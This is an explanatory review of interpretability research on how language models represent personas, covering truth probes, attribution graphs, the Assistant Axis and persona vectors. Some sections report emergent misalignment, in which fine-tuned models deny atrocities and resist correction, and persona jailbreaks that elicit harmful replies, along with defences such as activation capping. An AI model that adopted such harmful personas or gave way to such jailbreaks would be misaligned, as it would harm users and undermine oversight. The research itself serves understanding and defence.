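| Replace the last prompt token's vector at layer 14 with the predicted sum | 14 of 24 |
| Subtract the persona's effect from that vector | 15 of 24 |
| Remove the persona from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's effect made almost no difference, so the predicted sum's success in this test doesn't show that the persona works through that vector. The cosines are better evidence that the two effects add.

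Xu also tried the reverse, replacing the persona's description with "a thoughtful person" and inserting the predicted vector at layer 14. The median divergence from the real persona's reply fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the actual vector from the full prompt lowered it to 2.64. Inserting predicted vectors at up to nine layers did no better than inserting one. Xu concludes that the model keeps using the persona's description through attention as it writes. Blocking attention to those words during the reply would test this. If Xu is right, patching the end of the prompt can miss most of a persona's influence on a long answer.

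### What a character believes

A persona can also call for a wrong answer, because the character either knows less than the model or has mistaken beliefs. A model playing a preschooler shouldn't be able to give a square root, and one playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an idea physicists later abandoned. The model may still represent the claim about the aether as false and say it only to fit the role, or the role may have changed what the model represents as true.

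Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They used ten historical figures and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they generated 120 statements the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics the character would have rejected. All the statements are false by modern standards, so a general tendency to rate falsehoods higher would affect both sets equally.

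They trained a linear probe on 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact. To score a new statement, they placed it in the user's turn and applied the probe to the residual stream at its last token. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lift is how much a statement's score rises when the model takes on a persona. Placing the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change the results.

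With only a system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time. Probe scores fell for both the falsehoods the character believed and those it rejected, but they fell less for the believed ones. This difference appeared for all 15 characters, though the believed falsehoods still scored close to the rejected ones and did not reach the range of true statements.

Fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies raised the probe's average score for false statements the character would believe by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. In Llama, these statements ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would have accepted. They must have started at nearly 0.4, so the probe may respond partly to plausibility. The researchers acknowledge that it may track something other than belief.

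The model's behaviour also suggested a shallow commitment to the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a reply for the fine-tuned Llama that stated a falsehood the character believed, then said that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. It defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have known. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character.

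Open character training, a more thorough method, had a larger effect. It first trains the model to follow a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. Llama then defended 62% of the believed falsehoods and denied modern truths more often. At layer 56, the probe's scores for believed falsehoods rose by 0.20 relative to those for rejected falsehoods, whereas ordinary persona fine-tuning produced no such rise. So training a character can change the probe's readings of truth, but a model can speak in character without that change.

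### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave such answers to 6% of open-ended questions and Qwen 3 8B to 10%, up from zero.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested these models on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. The average lift was 0.28 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen 3 8B, although the training data concerned medicine. Llama defended 56% of false claims when challenged. Its answers to follow-up questions were consistent with the claim 82% of the time, compared with 35% after persona fine-tuning.

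The contrast with persona fine-tuning is probably real, but the figure of 0.28 exaggerates it. The two kinds of statement about atrocities had the largest lifts of the 13 kinds tested. In Llama, the average lift over all 13 was about 0.11, and the lift for ordinary factual falsehoods was 0.01. The high defence rates are also less specific than they look, because the misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, including simple errors of geography, and seem to have become more resistant to correction in general.

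A control for the amount of training supports the contrast in Llama. The researchers trained it to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples as for bad medical advice. With 7,049 examples, the character's false beliefs rose by 0.17, while the falsehoods about atrocities rose by 0.44 in the misaligned model. But in Qwen, with 4,000 examples, both increases were close to zero. In every comparison, the misaligned models defended their claims far more often than the Lovelace models did.

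Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They contrast a cosine of 0.58 between the old and new directions under emergent misalignment with 0.97 under persona fine-tuning, but they measured the two at different layers. At layer 56, where they measured 0.58, the average cosine was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for open character training. So rotation doesn't distinguish emergent misalignment from character training. It also doesn't explain the lift, which was larger with the original probe.

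Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. Labels in the training data may also matter. The persona-trained models learned Darwin's views under a prompt that named Darwin, and the researchers tested them with that prompt. The bad medical advice had no label, so the model could less easily attribute it to someone else. Under the persona selection model, the advice would count as evidence about what sort of Assistant the model is supposed to be.

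### Factuality that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that role-play barely affects the truth probe. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and recorded the residual stream at that word. A linear probe trained on general questions learned to distinguish factual answers from false ones. The margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, so it is negative when the false answer scores as more factual.

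A prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two examples, was enough to reverse the margin. Such a probe might detect only the answer that fits the context, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both normal and opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify the factual answer in either case.

They then gave Gemma a prewritten conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still gave the right reading for general science questions, but the margin became negative for questions about chakras. Gemma's own accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on the general questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though it is harder to say which answers are factual on that topic.

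In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in knowledge. The swings support this explanation, because a model that had lost a fact could not recover it a turn later just by changing sides. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe likewise tracked the evil persona's preferences even where they conflicted with the Assistant's.

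The evidence covers only a few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change. The probe also works on an answer already in the text, so its readings can't show what caused that answer.

### Reconciling the two results

One difference is where the researchers applied their probes. After "Yes" alone, the residual stream may show whether "yes" was the right thing for this speaker to say, while at the end of a full statement it may show more about the statement itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn, but they still used full statements.

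The topic of the context is probably more important. The Darwin prompt described his era, his style and the limits of his knowledge, but it did not mention the aether. The chakra conversation was about the claims that Lampinen and colleagues tested, while representations of general facts stayed stable. Similarly, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that in larger models relevant context turned the representation of a statement's truth further than random context did. Small movements still need careful interpretation, because Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes often respond to context that should be irrelevant to a sentence's truth.

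The layer may matter too. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie about whether statements were true. At each layer, they computed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, at right angles in the middle layers, and almost opposite in the late ones. The model seems to represent the fact the same way in both cases before transforming it to suit the instruction. The directions also rotated when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion, and even when it had to work out left and right from another person's viewpoint.

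Some of this reversal is unavoidable near the point of answering, because an honest model answers "True" to a true statement and a lying one answers "False". But patching showed that the rotation has a cause in the middle layers. When Yang and colleagues copied the average output of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones, both the answers and the truth direction moved toward lying. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

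Depth can't fully explain the conflict, though. In Gemma, the reversal was present from the first layers where a probe could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the network. If the chakra conversation worked like an instruction to lie, we would expect to find earlier layers where the fact was still readable in its usual direction.

A single layer can also contain several truth directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. These probes worked well on one another's statements, but did little better than chance when the model lied to agree with a user or had been prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the settings together worked in every one. So a probe that fails or reverses under role-play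 may be using a direction that separates true statements from false ones only in some settings, while another direction still separates them under role-play.

Assistant training may make sycophantic lies harder to detect. In the base version of the same Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truths detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. The general truth direction, which is the easiest to find across different kinds of truth, may also contribute little to the model's answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering along this direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased it.

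## A model playing a preschooler that says it does not know a square root

In August 2025, Isaac Kauvar described a small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. Kauvar gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the system prompt "You are a preschool student. Answer directly" and asked for the square root of 27. It replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." It correctly answered 3√3 when it had no system prompt or was told it was a graduate student.

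The change is much clearer than the slight differences in accuracy between "good" and "bad" students. Kauvar traced it with an attribution graph, which follows a computation through thousands of small units instead of whole layers or attention heads.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons.

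Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If its pattern is strong enough there, the feature becomes active and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Researchers train the transcoder to match the real MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes.

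When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with the transcoder, the top next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, they correct the transcoder's errors by adding back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) and the rescaling factors at their values from the real run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, though it may compute that output through different steps.

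### Calculating the edges

With attention and rescaling frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source × effective weight from source to target

The effective weight adds up all the direct routes between the two nodes, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active only if that sum exceeds its threshold.

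An invented graph has three nodes: a feature for preschool children, a feature for speaking as a child, and the logit of the word "don't". The preschool feature has an activation of 4, with effective weights of 0.5 to the child-speech feature and 0.25 to the logit. The child-speech feature has a threshold of 1.5 and a weight of 1.5 to the logit.

- Preschool to child speech: 4 × 0.5 = 2, which exceeds the threshold, so child speech has an activation of 2.
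- Child speech to the logit: 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- Preschool to the logit: 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The logit rises by 4 in total. The preschool feature contributes 1 directly, and the other 3 also depend on it. The graph predicts that switching off the child-speech feature would lower the logit by 3.

Thresholds make the effects of large changes harder to predict. If we halved the preschool feature's activation to 2, the child-speech feature would receive only 1, which is too little to activate it. The total contribution to the logit would fall from 4 to 0.5, rather than to 2 as it would if the effect were proportional. The edges describe the computation on this prompt and can be unreliable for predicting what would happen on another.

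A real graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by scoring each node by its share of the influence on the output, counted over all paths. In the example, three-quarters of the logit's input comes from child speech and one-quarter comes directly from the preschool feature. Because child speech gets all its input from the preschool feature, the preschool feature's total share is ¼ + ¾ × 1 = 1. Removing the nodes with the lowest scores typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

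### Testing a graph on the real model

A graph is a hypothesis about the real model, because the replacement model might use different steps. To test it, researchers strengthen, weaken or reverse a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the right tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9, as though both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

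Across many pairs of features in the 18-layer model, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers with the strongest effect. Such tests can confirm the main paths but provide little evidence about individual edges.

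### What error nodes and fixed attention leave out

The part of an MLP's output that the features did not reproduce appears in the graph as an error node. Edges lead out of an error node but none lead in, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to write malware, using scrambled capitalization and spelling in the request. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the words of the request were error nodes, and the researchers could not find what triggered the refusal.

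The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it shows what information heads carry from one token to another but not why they attended to those tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, it chose (B), 1945. In the graph, that answer comes from a feature for text following "(b)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads in Chinchilla that produce the letter do so by attending to the correct option's label. Fixing attention therefore hides much of the choice.

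Context can also change an answer through attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), tested Claude Haiku 3.5 on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for harm and refusal together reduced certain heads' attention to the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

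They analysed the heads using features from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. This matters for personas because a character might change an answer mainly by changing what the heads attend to. An ordinary attribution graph would then show the result of the persona's influence but not its cause.

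### From "preschool student" to "I don't know"

In Kauvar's graph, the words "preschool student" activate features for preschool-age children, although the prompt does not mention an age or contain the word "child". These features lead to others for role-playing as a child. Some of the role-play features respond to text in which a child is speaking, and others to the Assistant playing an assigned role. The role-play features strengthen a path labelled "unknown answer", which leads to "I don't know".

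A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also affects the "unknown answer" path. Kauvar compared its activity across several versions of the prompt.

| System prompt | Question | Feature for hard problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | Square root of 27 | Active | Gives the answer |
| Preschool student | Square root of 27 | Active | Says it doesn't know |
| Preschool student | Square root of 25 | Inactive | Gives the answer |
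| Preschool student | Square root of 25 | Activated by steering | Becomes more likely to refuse |

The simplest explanation is that the influences of the hard-problem feature and the preschool persona add together, and the model says "I don't know" only when their sum is large enough. Neither is enough alone, since the graduate student answers while the feature is active and the preschooler gives the root of 25. The steering result in the last row supports this explanation. Without that result, we could explain the preschooler's answer just as well by the root of 25 being a very familiar fact.

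Kauvar also steered the feature for a child speaking, without assigning the model a persona. Asked "How old are you?", the model normally replied that it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic. When Kauvar steered the feature at three times its strength, the model replied, "I'm 5 years old!" Since steering alone changed the answer, the model's stated age is persona-driven.

A strong push might make a model claim many different identities, so how often this happens matters. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of replies, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked, "Who are you?" In about 4% of replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Another language model classified the replies, and no human checked its labels. If Claude is at all similar, an arbitrary push would rarely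 make it claim to be a character, and even more rarely a small child. The reply about being five is therefore decent evidence that Kauvar labelled the feature correctly.

This result is weaker evidence about the square root, because it shows that the feature can make the model speak as a child but doesn't test whether speaking as a child leads it to answer "I don't know". A direct test would steer the same feature with no system prompt and ask for the square root of 27. If the persona works as the graph suggests, steering should make the model less likely to answer 3√3.

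We also can't tell from the reply whether the model calculated 3√3 and withheld it because a preschooler wouldn't know it, or whether the persona prevented the calculation. A probe for the answer, trained on ordinary square-root questions and applied under the preschool prompt, could help distinguish these possibilities.

Kauvar calls the study a first attempt and the path a "proposed subcircuit". Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The graph covers only one prompt, and the model might use another path when it plays a preschooler who declines to name the capital of Mongolia.

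### The route for unknown answers

Claude Haiku 3.5 also says it doesn't know things when it is not playing a child. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of "can't answer" features leads the model to decline questions by default. Features for familiar people and things suppress this group. The name "Michael Jordan" turns them off, for example, but the invented name "Michael Batkin" does not. Suppressed features are inactive and don't appear in an ordinary attribution graph, so the researchers found the group by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

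The preschool persona therefore probably leads to "I don't know" by activating features the model already uses for questions it can't answer, so the model would not need a separate mechanism for a child's ignorance. This is plausible because the features have similar labels and both cases involve the same model. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that the same features are active for the preschooler and for Michael Batkin.

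Some evidence suggests that such a route exists before assistant training. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, trained on a base model to break its activations into features, and found directions that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing. Steering the chat version along these directions made it refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about ones it didn't. Assistant training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. However, the model was a small Gemma, and recognising a name may not work like judging a calculation.

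The label "unknown answer" can also mislead readers into thinking that these features track what the model knows. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls knowledge, and do not encode whether its answer is true. In the preschooler's case, the link to knowledge is even weaker, because the path is active for a question the model can answer. Anyone who monitored these features to detect gaps in Claude's knowledge would wrongly conclude that it didn't know the square root.

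### Tracing circuits in neurons

More recent work suggests that the transcoder may not be needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution formula closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

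They judged a circuit by two measures based on the logit difference between the verb forms. For faithfulness, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. If the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 0 with all neurons at their averages and 4.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. For completeness, they set the circuit's neurons to their averages instead, which should remove the logit difference. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both.

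Because neurons are part of the model, this method has no error nodes from an imperfect copy. But it still freezes attention, so a neuron graph would be no better at explaining why a head attended to the words "preschool student".

Neurons are useful in a graph only if we can tell what they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that earlier researchers relied too much on what makes a neuron fire and too little on what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", but an automatic description based on what activates it did not mention the name.

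Shone and Dunlap answer three objections to using neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. This last result suggests that a persona could also be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable, though they did not test personas.

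The number of neurons a graph would need is less settled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got bigger, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron is easy to interpret, a graph of a large model may have too many neurons for a person to read.

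Features and neurons are both hard to label correctly. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labelling mistakes even with addition, where they could later check each feature on every two-digit problem. A label such as "role-playing as a child" can't be checked this way. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates labelling. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output. A language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted which input words mattered about as well as human ones (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78), and predicted effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

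Neurons also make it easier to test whether a persona uses mechanisms from the base model. A transcoder trained on one checkpoint may not fit another, but fine-tuning normally leaves the neurons in place, so researchers can compare each one before and after. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with models trained to have hidden behaviours or emergent misalignment, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. To test the preschooler in an open model, researchers could find the neurons that lead from the child persona to "I don't know", then check whether they have the same effect in the base model when a child in a story faces a hard sum.

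## Where the Assistant persona is represented

Kauvar's graph covered one character in one prompt. Other researchers have looked for a more general representation that indicates at any point whether a model is speaking as the Assistant or as someone else. They have also checked whether base models already have this representation. If they do, post-training might have adapted an existing character instead of building a new one.

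### From 275 roles to one axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each reply was fully in character, partly in character (still admitting to being an AI) or out of character. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the fully in-character replies, and separately over those of the partly in-character replies. These averages are the role vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 of them.

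Principal component analysis finds the main ways in which such vectors differ. It first subtracts the average vector from each one. The first component is the direction along which the results vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Suppose the subtraction leaves the analyst at (3, −1), the ghost at (−3, −1) and the chef at (0, 2). The first component is horizontal and separates the analyst from the ghost. It accounts for 18 of the 24 units of squared distance from the average, or 75% of the variance. The second component is vertical and separates the chef from the other two.

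In the real models, covering 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was much the same in all three, with professional roles such as analyst and reviewer at one end and roles such as bard, trickster and ghost at the other. When the models answered the questions as themselves, their average activation lay almost at the professional end of this component. On the next nine components, it lay well within the range of the roles.

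Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between averages:

axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. The researchers recommend this definition because the first component might represent something else in another model.

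The axis depends partly on the list of roles. A list that includes both ghosts and analysts will produce a strong contrast between theatrical and plain prose, and averaging over the words of a reply can't fully separate the persona from its writing style. The components also account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat replies.

### Moving a model along the axis

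Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis at every token. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while still calling themselves AIs. Steering slightly away from the Assistant made the models more likely to fully take on the character's identity. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. Under steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose.

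Steering the models toward the Assistant made them harder to jailbreak. Before steering, prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering considerably lowered the rate for the persona prompts, usually because the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

Activation capping is a gentler intervention that acts only when the activation h falls below a threshold τ along the axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1, then:

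capped h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose the threshold τ is 5. If h·v is 3, capping adds 2v, which raises h·v to 5, but if h·v is already 6, capping changes nothing. Capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

The axis measures how far the model is from the Assistant, but it doesn't identify which other character the model is playing. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one turn and gave it a harmful request in the next. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet Qwen complied more often as the demon. Position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful replies, at 0.39 to 0.52.

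The axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compares axes extracted from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Their cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in the same language agreed at 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so noise explains little of the difference. However, the axes had similar effects despite pointing in quite different directions. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

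### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the axis exists before post-training. In the first, they fed the instruction-tuned Gemma's replies into its base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the tuned model's, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99.

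These figures are high partly because both models were given the same text, so a pirate's reply, for example, contained the same nautical words for both. The base model distinguishes the characters' texts along nearly the same directions, but this doesn't show whether it would use those directions to play the characters. The 0.99 figure is the less informative of the two, because a role vector is an average activation and presumably includes a large part common to all text.

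In the second experiment, the researchers used the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the Assistant led the models to mention supportive professions and agreeable traits more often, and a spiritual or religious purpose less often. Anthropic's summary of the study lists therapists, consultants and coaches among the characters associated with the Assistant end of the axis.

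In a base model, the axis seems to represent helpful people. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Assistant is based mainly on these human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The steering result is the better evidence for this because it shows that the direction affects which speaker the base model produces.

### Vectors for single traits

A persona vector represents one trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) extracts these vectors from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait in some replies and not in others, then subtract the average activation for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". Steering with the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The vector also became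 active before an evil reply began, so researchers could use it to predict the reply's character.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as cruel or kind and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait.

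Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may exist earlier, since the method can't find them until the model writes coherently. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the fully post-trained model, though those from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite vector, while preference training weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps these directions and mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

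However, the directions did change during pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though that is far more overlap than two random directions would have. A push of length 10 along an early vector moves the activation about 3 units along the final direction and about 9.5 units at right angles to it.

The vector also depended on how the researchers elicited the trait. They extracted further evil vectors from dialogues and from stories, and the cosine similarity between any two of the three kinds was below 0.5. Steering with any of the three still made the model more evil. Successful steering with an early vector therefore shows that the later model responds to that direction, but it may normally use a different one to produce the trait.

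The main results also held in Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pre-training. But evil vectors from Apertus checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, close to the end of pre-training, had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

### While the model reads and while it writes

Role vectors are averages over a model's own words. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which part of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) looked at what happens between replies. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues' study in which a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They did not intervene in one run, and in another they applied capping only at the tokens the model wrote.

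The uncapped replies drifted away from the Assistant, while the capped ones stayed close to it. At the user's tokens, the two runs had nearly identical positions on the axis. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the network uses the axis to represent the user while it reads, and the model's own persona is active only while it writes.

The result comes from a single conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. The two runs may also have matched because the user's words largely determine the activations at those tokens. The persona could remain present in directions that Beckmann and Butlin did not measure.

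If the persona lapses during the user's turn, attention heads could restore it by reading information stored at earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen had already adopted the conscious persona, and shifted the information stored at only the model's own past tokens toward the Assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time.

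On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the average score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0-to-9 scale. So the model seems to recover its persona at least partly by attending to its own earlier replies. Xu similarly suggested that a model keeps drawing on a persona's description through attention as it writes.

The persona seems to be represented again before the first word of the reply, because the evil vector is already active at the end of the prompt when the reply will be evil. The end of the prompt is therefore a reasonable place to probe for a persona's influence, even if the user's own words are not.

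### What role-played characters keep

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Assistant's features stay active when a model plays someone else. They extracted the features from Gemma-3-4B-IT with sparse autoencoders. The model replied to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor named Jamy, an English teacher named Jane, a factory robot, and a dog named Poppy. It also wrote stories in which a character expressed an emotion.

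The researchers looked at the tokens between turns and the pronouns "you" and "I". They kept features that distinguished the settings and had a consistent effect when steered. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting, and used the same rule to compare the five speakers.

| Number of features shared by | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
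|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Assistant and all four characters | 24 | 20 | 9 |

One layer-17 feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers, including the dog. A layer-9 feature that makes the model describe itself as artificial was active in 47 to 99% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, nearly all the features for the Assistant's traits and nature were active in at most 2.2% of samples, but the feature for being artificial was an exception. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast between role-play and stories.

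Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds features of its own, while a story character lacks that core. However, the comparison with stories is not quite fair, because the Assistant and the role-played characters answered many of the same emotional messages, whereas the stories had no distressed user to comfort. A fairer test would have a story character reply to the same messages.

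They also found features for what they call "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing how it would play one. One feature was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, 45% of Jane's, at least 97.5% of the other characters', and all the stories. Suppressing it brought back the Assistant's usual manner. The feature sometimes became active in the Assistant without a role-play prompt, most often when the user expressed stress. This may be related to the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations.

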